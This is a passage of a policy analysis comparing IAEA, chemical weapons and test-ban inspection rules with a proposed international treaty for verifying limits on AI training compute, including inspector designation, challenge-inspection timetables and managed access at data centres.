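With N = 400, d = 94 and β = 0.05, the sample size is 13 drums. The inspectors pick the drums at random, weigh them and measure their radiation to estimate the enrichment. They also send small samples to the agency's laboratory near Vienna, because portable instruments could miss a small amount taken from every drum. Then they check the seals and review the camera footage.

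The agreement also limits inspectors' time. A plant of this kind may receive at most 100 person-days of routine inspection a year, plus 0.4 for each "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to highly enriched material. The imaginary plant's throughput is 80 effective kilograms, so its limit is 132 person-days. In practice, inspectors spend much less time at most sites. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they spent a little over 14,000 days in the field worldwide in 2023.

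In Vienna, analysts evaluate the measurements, and the agency tells the state what they found. If they find a discrepancy, the agency asks for an explanation and may send inspectors back. Analysts also compare the results with the state's other declarations and with outside information such as satellite images, trade data and news reports. Krawec thinks this comparison of separate sources makes the system work, because a false statement in one may conflict with the others.

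About once a year, the agency draws a conclusion about each state as a whole. In 2025, it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states had remained in peaceful use. For another 63 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, it drew this conclusion only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had undeclared activities. Shimizu (2026) said in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* that Japan has received the broader conclusion every year since 2004.

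Material accounting is weakest at large plants that handle plutonium. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, so a plant that separated 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1% could lose 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, within the error. Inspectors therefore rely heavily on continuous monitoring there. Japan and the IAEA jointly run an on-site laboratory at Rokkasho, where Japan has built a plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel.

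### How well the model fits AI

The standing right of access is the most attractive part of this system for an AI inspectorate. Most visits are uneventful, and governments benefit because a routine visit does not imply suspicion. Because visits are so common, refusals are also conspicuous, as North Korea's and Iran's have been.

AI hardware is in some ways easier to monitor than uranium. Belfield points out that each product on the main international list of dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Inspectors would therefore need sales records from very few companies. He adds that the case for monitoring hardware would be much weaker if developers found ways to train models across scattered sites or with much less computation.

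Chips are also easier to measure than uranium powder because they can be counted. The IAEA's sampling method would work well in a data centre with 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers. If 5% of the servers were empty, inspectors who opened just under 60 servers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

It is hard to decide how many missing chips matter. The draft AI treaty's threshold is so low that even three missing servers would matter. To have a 95% chance of noticing that three were missing, inspectors would have to open about 790 of the 1,250 servers. The IAEA can use small samples because a bomb needs a large and fairly fixed amount of material. AI has no such fixed amount, and better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability.

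An operator can also misuse a chip without moving it. To make a bomb from safeguarded uranium, a state has to divert the uranium, which leaves a gap in the accounts. But a chip used for a month on a banned training run can still be in its declared rack when inspectors come to count it. Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem, since an operator could secretly make weapons material in a declared enrichment plant. That tends to leave particles that inspectors can find in dust samples years later, while a training run leaves no comparable residue in the building.

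Inspectors could try to account for the chips' working time, as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. Under the assumptions used earlier, ten thousand H100s can do about 10²⁵ operations in a month. A 5% error in the accounts would be 5 × 10²³ operations, enough for one of the draft treaty's medium-sized training runs. Missing uranium may turn up at the next stocktaking, but nobody can go back and measure what a chip was doing last month.

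Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that dual use also makes AI hard to inspect. Sarin has no civilian use, they write, while the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. This contrast holds better for chemical weapons inspections than for the IAEA's, because uranium has civilian uses too. IAEA inspectors mostly avoid such judgements by checking whether all the material is where it should be. An AI treaty that capped computation could take the same approach, but one that banned dangerous capabilities would need inspectors who understood the models themselves.

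An AI inspectorate would struggle to hire and keep people who can read training code. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate could probably hire technicians on ordinary salaries and train them to count chips.

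The exemption of the nuclear-weapon states is a more serious objection, because two of them, the United States and China, lead the development of frontier AI. If an AI treaty copied the voluntary offers, each could list a few unimportant data centres and keep inspectors out of the rest. The exemption makes some sense in the NPT, whose safeguards are meant to stop additional countries from getting the bomb. But a limit on the largest training runs would achieve very little if it did not apply in the countries where companies carry them out. Scher and colleagues propose opening American and Chinese data centres to inspection, although they would give both governments a veto over the most important decisions.

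The IAEA's history suggests that an inspectorate is unlikely to be built quickly. The agency took four years from its founding to adopt its first safeguards rules, about another decade to introduce comprehensive safeguards agreements, and another quarter of a century to introduce the Additional Protocol. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, 44 still have no Additional Protocol. Three non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT had not brought any safeguards agreement into force by the end of 2025.

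Even small corrections can take decades, because each state has to agree to them. Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspections. The board decided in 2005 that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter text. Four states switched to it in 2025, but 11 still had the original version, and the agency can draw no conclusion about them. At a board meeting in June 2026, the European Union urged them to update or cancel their protocols. None of these countries is a likely nuclear power, so the delay has probably done little harm. A similar delay in AI could do much more harm, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months and inspection procedures would need constant revision.

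Krawec examines 24 of the IAEA's tools separately and asks which could be useful for AI, without taking a side on whether AI needs its own IAEA. Of the three she discusses in detail, she rates a shared database of public information as the most feasible, because researchers could build it without any government's consent. Voluntary reports by companies come next. She rates compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre lowest, because they would require an international body with the power to demand them. Of the three tools, these lists also most resemble what makes nuclear safeguards work, so starting with the more feasible tools would leave the central problem of consent unsolved.

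Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend creating a new organisation rather than giving the IAEA extra duties, based partly on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. An international institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases under treaties with many members, while the countries in two-member treaties inspected each other in 95% of cases. This pattern makes sense because two rivals can each send their own experts and judge the evidence themselves, but a hundred states can hardly all inspect one another. It does not prove that either arrangement works better.

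If the United States and China agree to limits on AI, they may therefore prefer to inspect each other directly, as Washington and Moscow did at missile factories. Other countries would then have to decide whether to accept international inspectors at home while relying on two governments' word about most of the world's computing power. That would raise the same complaint that West Germany and Japan made in the 1960s, and a voluntary offer by the two powers to open a few data centres to inspection would probably not answer it.

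## How individual inspectors are accepted, admitted and sent home

A state that has agreed to inspections still has a say over each person who carries them out. Suppose the IAEA hires a Kenyan physicist and wants to send her to a fuel plant in South Korea, which has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency's board must approve her as an inspector, South Korea must have the chance to reject her, and she may need a South Korean visa. If South Korea accepts her, it can still withdraw its acceptance later.

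### The right to object

Acceptance of a named inspector is called designation, and the procedure is nearly as old as the IAEA. *The Agency's Inspectors*, an IAEA memorandum circulated in 1961, required the director general to tell a state the proposed inspector's name, nationality and grade. The state then had 30 days to say whether it accepted the inspector.

The model for comprehensive safeguards agreements kept the rule that the director general may designate only inspectors the state has accepted. A foreign ministry can therefore keep an inspector out by not answering the agency's proposal, although this would breach its duty to reply within 30 days. For the first inspections under a new agreement, however, the agency can designate inspectors temporarily if the procedure takes too long.

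The Additional Protocol reversed the earlier rule by treating a failure to reply as acceptance. Under the version for 13 European Union countries, the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), an inspector is accepted unless the IAEA receives a rejection from Euratom, the European atomic energy body, within three months. Germany therefore cannot use this procedure to refuse an inspector by itself. When the US State Department recommended the American version in 2002, it noted that the United States had already followed similar procedures voluntarily for several years and could still withdraw its acceptance of an inspector later.

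The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which governs inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has stricter rules. Every member state receives the full list of proposed inspectors and has 30 days to object, with or without a reason. If a state objects to someone it has already accepted, the objection takes effect 30 days later. Once the OPCW has notified a state of an inspection, the state may not seek to remove anyone from that team.

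The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never come into force, has the same bar on late objections. According to *On-Site Inspections*, a US analysis of the treaty's inspection rules, the bar is meant to stop a state about to be inspected from using objections to delay or prevent the visit.

The IAEA's agreements lack this protection. The agency must name the inspectors when it announces a routine inspection, and the state may object to an inspector at any time after accepting her. South Korea could therefore learn on Monday that the Kenyan physicist was coming the following week and ask the agency on Tuesday to withdraw her designation. The agency would then have to propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the board, but the model agreement does not specify how many refusals would justify this.

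| | Model safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to answer | 30 days | Three months | 30 days | 30 days |
| Effect of silence | Not accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Later objection | No waiting period | No waiting period | Takes effect after 30 days | Takes effect after 30 days |
| Objection after notice of an inspection | Allowed | Allowed | Barred for that inspection | Barred for that inspection |
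| Visa | As quickly as possible | Within one month of a request | Within 30 days of acknowledging the list | Within 48 hours, or on arrival |

The chemical weapons rules also apply the designation procedure to both states when one has a facility on the other's territory, so either can reject an inspector. If an AI treaty copied this rule, either Japan or Malaysia could reject an inspector for a Japanese-rented data centre in Malaysia. This would settle a question the draft AI treaty leaves open, but it would make rejections more likely because both states would have to accept each inspector.

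### Visas and arrival

An accepted inspector still needs a visa to enter the country. The Additional Protocol requires one that is valid for at least a year and allows several entries. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires one valid for at least two years. States issue this visa when the inspector joins the list, so in principle she has it before anyone suspects a particular factory.

The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) also lets the agency's officials travel on a United Nations laissez-passer, a document similar to a passport. States that have accepted the agreement must recognise the laissez-passer and deal with visa applications "as speedily as possible". This wording sets no deadline, so an applicant has little basis for complaint if a consulate takes three weeks.

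Three weeks would be far too long for a challenge inspection under the draft AI treaty. Even its lists of pre-approved inspectors would be of little use if those inspectors then had to apply for visas. Negotiators could copy the chemical weapons rule. They could also borrow from the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which lets a state issue visas at the airport if it does so immediately.

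When a chemical weapons inspection team lands, the state must let it in at once and, if necessary, help it reach the site within 12 hours. Border officials may check the team's equipment and exclude any item that lacks the right documents or does not match its description on the approved list. AI inspectors would probably face long arguments over their equipment, because governments would worry about connecting any foreign device to their servers. With an approved list, most of those arguments would at least take place before the inspection.

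### Protection while working

Inspectors need some protection from the host state's police and courts. Otherwise, a government could stop an inspection by arresting the inspector, or learn what she suspects by reading her notes. The 1959 IAEA agreement protects her from lawsuits and prosecution over her official work, even after she leaves the job. While she is inspecting or travelling for an inspection, it also protects her from arrest and bars the authorities from seizing her luggage or interfering with her papers. These protections apply only as far as her work requires. The agency must waive her immunity if keeping it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests.

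States have to make these promises binding under their own law. In Britain, for example, the *Experts* part of a government order protects outside specialists who inspect for the IAEA from lawsuits over their official acts.

The chemical weapons rules protect inspectors more, giving them many of the protections that diplomats have. Local courts cannot prosecute them even for private acts, and the police may not enter their lodgings without consent. Inspectors must still respect local law. If the state thinks someone has abused these protections, it holds talks with the head of the OPCW.

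Under this protection, an inspector might leave a data centre with a laptop full of notes on training code, and the host state would have no right to look at what she had copied. However, the 1959 IAEA agreement lets the agency and a state agree on security precautions for papers and coded messages. An AI inspectorate could use a similar clause to require inspectors to take notes on a computer that stays in the building, under seals from both sides.

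If a state accuses an IAEA inspector of abusing her immunity, the two sides first consult. If they cannot agree, they can ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, which both must accept as decisive. The state may then withhold the privilege that was abused, but not in a way that stops the agency from doing its main work. This procedure is fair for a dispute over customs duties, but a government that thought an inspector was stealing model weights would be unlikely to wait for the court, and would probably ask the agency to take her off the list.

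### Expelling a diplomat, rejecting an inspector and ending a mission

News reports often describe any forced departure as an expulsion, but the legal basis for it can vary a great deal.

Under Article 9 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a state may declare a foreign diplomat persona non grata at any time without explaining why. The diplomat's government must then recall the person or end their duties. If it does not do so within a reasonable time, the host state can stop treating the person as a diplomat. This power suits relations between two governments because the diplomat works for the other government, which can expel someone in return.

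An inspector from an international body does not represent her own country, so it would make little sense for South Korea to punish Kenya for what a Kenyan IAEA employee wrote in a report. The United Nations has long maintained that the persona non grata rule does not apply to its officials, because the rule covers diplomats whom one state sends to another, while UN staff answer only to the secretary-general. A government with evidence of misconduct should give it to the secretary-general, who can investigate and decide whether to remove the official.

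Ethiopia ignored this position during the war in Tigray. On 30 September 2021 its foreign ministry declared seven senior UN officials personae non gratae, accused them of meddling in the country's internal affairs and gave them 72 hours to leave. They included the head of the UN children's agency in Ethiopia and several officials who coordinated humanitarian aid. The UN replied that the persona non grata rule did not apply to its officials. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for written evidence of wrongdoing, and Ethiopia's ambassador said his government had no legal obligation to justify its decision. All seven left within days. The UN may well have been right about the law, but it had no way to keep its staff in the country against the government's will.

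A state that has accepted the IAEA's 1959 agreement with its members may not order IAEA officials to leave because of their official activities. It can order an ordinary official to leave if she abuses her right of residence through activities outside her job. The state's foreign minister must approve the order after consulting the agency's director general. The director general may appear on the official's behalf in any expulsion proceedings. To order the director general or a deputy to leave, the state must use the procedure for diplomats.

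However, this rule does not stop a state from withdrawing its acceptance of an inspector. South Korea could not lawfully order the Kenyan physicist to leave over findings it disliked, but it could have her designation withdrawn without giving a reason. She would keep her job and could still inspect plants in other countries, but for South Korea the result would be much the same as expelling her.

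When a state asks a whole mission to leave, sending replacements cannot solve the problem. In June 2023 Mali told the Security Council that it no longer consented to the UN peacekeeping force on its territory. The Council ended the mission two weeks later, and the force withdrew by the end of the year. Peacekeepers of that kind need the host's continuing consent, but a comprehensive safeguards agreement stays in force for as long as the state belongs to the NPT. A member that expels every inspector, as North Korea did in 2002, is therefore in a legal dispute with the IAEA even if it can enforce the expulsion.

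In October 1997 Iraq ordered the American members of the UN weapons inspection team to leave but said the others could stay. The inspectors were there under a Security Council decision, and Iraq had no right to choose them by nationality. When Iraq expelled the Americans in November, the team's head, Richard Butler, withdrew almost everyone else. The Americans returned with the others about a week later, after Russia mediated. Butler's response kept Iraq from deciding who could inspect it, but it also nearly halted inspections for several days.

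### Iran's decisions in 2007 and 2023

Iran has used the right to reject inspectors more prominently than any other country. The IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, in force since May 1974, follows the model agreement and lets Iran object to an inspector at any time.

In December 2006 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran for refusing to suspend uranium enrichment. Iran's parliament responded with a law requiring the government to reconsider its cooperation with the IAEA, and in January 2007 Iran barred 38 inspectors. The agency said it was discussing the matter with Iran but still had enough designated inspectors to do its work.

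Iran rejected two more inspectors in June 2010 and accused them of filing a false report about equipment at a laboratory in Tehran. The agency stood by the report and the inspectors. Later that year, it complained that Iran's repeated objections to inspectors who knew its facilities were hampering inspections. The agency was more concerned about losing their experience than about the number of inspectors.

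In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. Diplomats told news agencies that there were eight and that they were French and German. Days earlier, the United States, Britain, France and Germany had led criticism of Iran at the agency's board. Iran's foreign ministry said that those four governments had used the board for political purposes and that Iran was acting within its rights.

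Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, condemned Iran's decision as disproportionate. He conceded that the safeguards agreement formally allowed it. But the inspectors included some of the agency's leading enrichment experts, and he said Iran had removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country.

Losing this small group did more harm than losing the 38 in 2007, because its members were harder to replace. A new inspector can learn to check seals fairly quickly, but may need years to know a plant well enough to notice that some pipes have moved.

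In June 2024 the board asked Iran to reverse its decision, but Iran did not. That November, Iran agreed to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors. The board then passed another resolution criticising Iran, and Iran did not accept them. The agreement with Iran gave the board no way to appoint the inspectors without Iran's consent.

### How many inspectors an AI inspectorate could lose

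Objections to the technicians who count chips would probably do an AI inspectorate little harm, but objections to the specialists who read training code would do much more, because few people can read it well and many of them work for American or Chinese companies.

Suppose the inspectorate had 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, and 25 of them were specialists of this kind. Suppose also that ten of the 25 were American, and eight from other countries had worked for American AI companies. If China rejected all 18, seven would remain. If three of the seven were Chinese and the treaty barred inspectors from checking their own country, only four could visit a Chinese data centre, and the inspectorate would also need them elsewhere.

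*On-Site Inspections* explains that the test-ban treaty already bars nationals of both the requesting and the inspected state from the inspection team, to avoid any appearance of favouritism. This makes sense for nuclear tests, since many countries have seismologists and radiation experts. An AI treaty should probably not copy this for specialist teams, because if the United States requested an inspection in China, the rule would exclude nationals of the two countries with the most AI expertise.

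When rivals inspect each other, each has to admit the other's nationals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. If either side could have rejected inspectors for their nationality, there would have been no inspections. The United States and China might accept each other's nationals more readily if each knew that its own inspectors needed the other's consent.

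The draft AI treaty creates a similar incentive for medium-sized training runs. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run, so China could not start one in Shenzhen if it kept rejecting the American inspectors. But a state that refused a resident inspector or a challenge team would lose nothing immediately and might gain time to hide something, so limits on objections matter most for those inspections.

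An AI treaty could require each state to accept enough specialists for the inspectorate to rotate them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its inspectors. But the convention sets no minimum number. If a state's refusals leave too few inspectors, the head of the OPCW refers the matter to its Executive Council. Under the draft AI treaty, the United States or China could veto any action over its own refusals. A fixed minimum would work better, especially if the treaty treated the remaining candidates as accepted once a state had used up its objections.

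States would have some good reasons to object to an inspector's past employer. An engineer who had left Google might be lenient when inspecting its data centres because she still had friends there or owned shares in the company. She might also notice something useful to Google while inspecting a competitor. Barring her from Google's sites would address the first risk, but addressing the second would mean barring her from every other company's sites too, so she could not work as an inspector if both rules were applied strictly.

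The inspectorate could instead make less drastic rules, requiring inspectors to sell their shares in AI companies, not to inspect a former employer for a few years, and not to join a company they had inspected until some time after leaving the inspectorate. Each of these rules would make recruitment even harder. Governments or companies could lend the inspectorate engineers and keep paying their salaries, but other states would then have even more reason to doubt the engineers' loyalty.

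Limits on how long inspectors can serve raise a similar problem. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the OPCW's seven-year limit on staff tenure already causes a brain drain. In AI, a similar limit would regularly send people back to the industry with fresh knowledge of its most secret sites. Longer careers would mean fewer departures and let inspectors get to know particular data centres, though Iran's decision in 2023 shows that a state may remove the inspectors who have that experience.

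## Short-notice inspections and the limits a state may set on site

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one state requests because it suspects another of breaking a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for such visits, and Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in their draft AI treaty on them. Article IX of the convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives states the right to request a challenge inspection. Part X of the verification annex, reproduced in the same Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable.

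### A chemical weapons inspection, hour by hour

Suppose Norway suspects that someone is making nerve agent in a Portuguese warehouse that Portugal has never declared. Norway sends a request to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council and to the director-general at the same time. The request must identify the rule Norway thinks Portugal has broken and give the information behind Norway's suspicion. The director-general acknowledges the request within an hour, and preparations for the inspection begin as soon as the request is complete.

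The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of all its members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, so abstaining has the same effect as voting to let the inspection go ahead. Neither Norway nor Portugal may take part in the vote.

Portugal must get at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Norway can withhold the warehouse's exact location until then, and may also propose an observer to accompany the team. Portugal can refuse the observer, but the inspectors must record the refusal in their report.

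The remaining deadlines run from the team's arrival at the airport. By hour 12, Portugal must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. By hour 24, it must accept the boundary that Norway has drawn around the warehouse or propose another. Any boundary Portugal proposes must contain all of Norway's, so Portugal can keep the inspectors further back for a while but cannot exclude a building. By hour 36, it must have taken the team to the boundary. The inspectors can then watch the exits, check departing lorries, and take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may not search people or private cars.

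If the two sides still disagree about the boundary, they have another 72 hours to negotiate, after which Portugal's version applies. But by hour 108 Portugal must in any case let the team into the area Norway originally requested. Including the 12 hours' notice, Portugal has up to five days between learning of the inspection and opening the warehouse. The wait is much shorter at most declared sites, where the boundary is already settled. The team must reach the boundary within 24 hours, and the briefing before entry may last no more than three hours.

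Once inside, the team has 84 hours unless Portugal agrees to an extension. Portugal must allow "the greatest degree of access", but under a procedure called managed access, it negotiates with the inspectors over which rooms they see and what they do there, and it may cover equipment and put away papers unrelated to chemical weapons. If Portugal keeps an object covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the object has nothing to do with chemical weapons, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

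The inspectors' report must assess how much access they received. The Council then considers whether Portugal broke the convention and whether Norway abused its right to request an inspection. If Norway did, the Council considers whether Norway should pay some of the costs.

A state can empty a warehouse in five days, but chemical traces can last for years. In 1992, investigators found traces of sarin in bomb craters at Birjinni, a Kurdish village in Iraq, nearly four years after the attack.

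### Why no state has asked for one

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997. By 2002, some officials and analysts were worried that the procedure would lose credibility if no state used it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states avoid formally accusing a suspected violator that has a great power as its patron. Syria, which had Russia's support, is the obvious example. But Russia could not have vetoed an inspection there, because stopping one takes 31 votes in the Council, and Russia did not have that much support. According to The Century Foundation, an American think tank, the Council voted down a Russian-Iranian plan that Western diplomats saw as an attempt to confuse or derail the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia's protection probably mattered more at the next stage, since it could veto any punishment in the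 Security Council. A government might well decide that an inspection was not worth the trouble if no punishment could follow.

Governments also had another way to investigate. From April 2014, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to Syria under an agreement with the Syrian foreign ministry. A joint OPCW-UN panel, relying partly on the mission's work, concluded in 2016 that forces loyal to the government had carried out at least three chlorine attacks. The government denied this. Other states did not have to make a formal accusation, but the mission depended on Syrian cooperation. Its team reached Damascus a week after the attack on Douma on 7 April 2018 and needed another week to get into the town.

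On the day the team arrived, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three states should have requested a challenge inspection instead. There was just about enough time, since the convention allows at most five days between notice and entry. But naming a site would have given Syria up to five days to clear it. If the inspectors had then found nothing, Syria could have claimed this proved its innocence, and the accusers might have exposed an intelligence source.

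A state that requests an inspection also has to know where to look. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to test samples in England but did not request an inspection in Russia. A small stock of nerve agent could have been in almost any laboratory there, and finding nothing in the wrong one would have helped Russia.

Another deterrent is that the accused state can respond with a request of its own. For example, Cuba has accused the United States of violating the convention at its Guantánamo Bay base, and an American request elsewhere might prompt a Cuban one.

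A more optimistic explanation is that the threat of inspection deters violations, so nobody needs to request one. This may be true of some countries, but chlorine attacks still took place in Syria after it joined the convention in 2013. The more convincing explanations suggest that the accuser takes most of the risk, while every other member shares the benefit. AI inspections would have the same problem, especially as the two most important states to inspect are great powers.

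### A vote in favour, or no vote at all

The test-ban treaty makes an inspection harder to start. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to vote in favour (CTBTO, 2023), so 22 members could block an inspection by abstaining. The treaty is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

The treaty's timetable is also slower. A request must be based on data from the treaty's worldwide monitoring network or on a state's own technical intelligence, such as satellite images. The accused state has 72 hours to respond with an explanation, and the Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. The team must arrive within six days of the request and start work within three more days.

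At first the inspectors may work only outdoors, except that they may pass through a building to reach a mine or cavern. They can ask to enter buildings once the Council has allowed the inspection to continue, which could be 32 days after the request. Even then, they must show that they cannot do the work from outside. The inspected state makes the final decision on access. It can also close off up to 50 square kilometres in separate restricted sites of at most four square kilometres each, but must give limited entry to inspectors who show a real need. Most data centre campuses could fit within a single site of that size.

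These delays are tolerable because an underground nuclear explosion leaves plenty of evidence outdoors. Aftershocks can help inspectors find the site, and radioactive gas may seep out for weeks. Argon-37, one of the gases they would look for, has a half-life of 35 days. Inspectors under an AI treaty could not wait that long and would need access to buildings from the start.

The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA get into a building much faster, on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if inspectors are already on the site. The two-hour rule works only because inspectors visit these sites regularly. An AI inspectorate could enter declared data centres about as quickly if it already had staff there, but it would have no staff at a secret one.

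Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that some AI inspections start automatically. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with information operators volunteered. An unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection without any state having to accuse another. The test-ban treaty also has a monitoring network, with 337 facilities, but a state must request an inspection and 30 others must vote for it.

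Suppose an operator declares that its 10,000 H100s were idle for a weekend, but grid data show that the site drew 10 megawatts throughout. The inspectorate could send a team under a rule that both governments had accepted years earlier. That would be less insulting than an accusation from a rival government, and the rival's fear of retaliation would matter much less.

The proposal leaves open how to set the triggers, which is probably the hardest part. If the network checked 1,000 data centres once a month and wrongly flagged 1% of them each time, it would order 120 unnecessary inspections a year. Many would be in the United States, and the draft AI treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. A less sensitive trigger would cause fewer false alarms but miss more violations. Operators would also learn the threshold and try to stay just below it.

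Automatic triggers would also depend on data supplied by states and companies. A government could delay its grid data or tell operators not to volunteer any data. Inspectors would still need the government to let them into the site. The proposal therefore deals well with states' reluctance to accuse one another, but much less well with a government determined to hide something.

### Whether inspectors could arrive in time

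Rearranging the earlier formula for computation gives the time that a training run needs:

operations required ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of that speed achieved).

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision number format. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use this format and reach half that speed. Sixteen H100s would then do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, the level at which the draft treaty requires approval.

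The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size would take 2.8 hours on 100,000 H100s if the chips worked together perfectly. In practice they would spend part of the time waiting for one another, especially with so many in such a short run. At the higher precision and 40% utilisation assumed earlier for an H100, the run would take about seven hours, still less than the shortest notice in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

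The table shows how many such runs a data centre could finish at the faster speed between notice and entry, assuming the minimum notice followed by every delay the rules allow.

| Rule | Time from notice to entry | Completed runs on 10,000 H100s | Completed runs on 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additional Protocol, inspectors already on site | 2 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Additional Protocol, other locations | 24 hours | 0 | 8 |
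| Draft AI treaty, challenge inspection | 24 hours | 0 | 8 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, most declared sites | 39 hours | 1 | 13 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, undeclared site | 5 days | 4 | 42 |
| Test-ban treaty, outdoors | About 9 days | 7 | About 75 |
| Test-ban treaty, inside a building | About 32 days | 27 | About 270 |

A government that wanted to cheat would probably have a banned run under way before it heard that inspectors were coming, and would use the notice period to finish the run and remove the evidence. At a very large data centre, even 24 hours would be ample time for that.

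Short notice periods would be more useful with a high compute limit in the treaty than with the draft's low one. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100s would take almost 12 days, so inspectors could arrive before it ended, even under the chemical weapons timetable. A secret project would also be easier to catch than a single run, because developers normally do many trial runs before a large one and more training afterwards.

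Inspectors who arrived too late to see the run would probably still find the chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has about 12,500 servers weighing roughly 1,600 tonnes in total, and removing them in a day would take a conspicuous number of lorries. Finding the chips at an undeclared site would be strong evidence, because the draft treaty does not allow a cluster of that size there. At a declared site, it would show only that the run had been possible.

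The model would be much easier to move. One with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an operator could send to another site in under three minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Even the two-hour notice would leave time for this. The chemical weapons rules for watching the exits would not prevent it, because they cover only vehicles, and someone could send a model through a cable or carry it out in a pocket. The draft AI treaty at least allows searches of people leaving the site.

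The operator could also delete its logs and wipe the drives. If the drives were encrypted, it would only have to destroy the keys. Electricity records would be harder to remove if a separate grid company kept them, and they could show that a site was running when the operator claimed it was idle. But a busy data centre uses a lot of power every day, so three extra hours of training might not stand out.

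Late inspectors would therefore need records that the operator could not quietly change after the run. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare their large training runs in advance. National law would require laboratories and cloud providers to keep tamper-evident records, in which any later change would show. A joint secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. Inspectors would then be checking evidence that already existed, so a day's delay would do much less harm. This could work at declared sites but not at a secret data centre, which would send no records.

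### What managed access could hide in a data centre

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site lists measures that a state may take under managed access, including covering computers, logging them off and turning off devices that display data. These measures are sensible in a chemical factory, where inspectors are interested in the tanks and pipes, but in a data centre they would hide most of what inspectors had come to see. An AI treaty therefore could not copy this part of the convention.

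If the treaty limits only the amount of computation, inspectors can do their work without reading a model's weights, the code and data used to train it, or the questions its users ask. The operator could withhold all of these, and could also cover security equipment and any machines that clearly have nothing to do with AI. A treaty that restricts training methods or dangerous capabilities would require much deeper access.

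The state would have to let inspectors see the chips, cables, electricity readings and job logs, and choose for themselves which servers to open. The logs would have to show how much computation each job did.

Codes could replace customers' names, as long as each customer kept the same code throughout. Otherwise, someone could split a run of 10²⁴ operations into slightly more than a hundred jobs, each below 10²², and submit each under a different code. Even with consistent codes, a customer could open a hundred accounts under false names. Inspectors would therefore need a way to check who was behind a group of similar jobs, perhaps by reading the contracts on the operator's premises without copying them.

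The chemical weapons rules also let a state offer "random selective access", in which inspectors choose a certain number of buildings or rooms to inspect. This works well for servers, since a moderate sample is likely to reveal a large shortage, but badly for a few large halls. If inspectors could enter three of a campus's ten halls, they would have only a 30% chance of choosing the one that contained a banned run.

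The two sides would argue over photographs because a picture of the cabling could reveal how a company trains its models. Under the test-ban treaty, the inspected state can supply its own photographer, examine every picture and keep any that show sensitive things unrelated to the inspection. It can also put pictures under joint seal on its territory, so that neither side can alter them unnoticed. These rules would suit a data centre fairly well, although the two sides might disagree about whether the cabling was unrelated to the inspection.

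The test-ban treaty also lets a state restrict radiation measurements to detecting whether a relevant type of radiation is present. An AI treaty could apply a similar restriction through a device that read the operator's full records but showed inspectors only whether any job had exceeded the limit. The host state would have to trust that the device was not secretly copying data, and the inspectors would have to trust that the host had not tampered with it.

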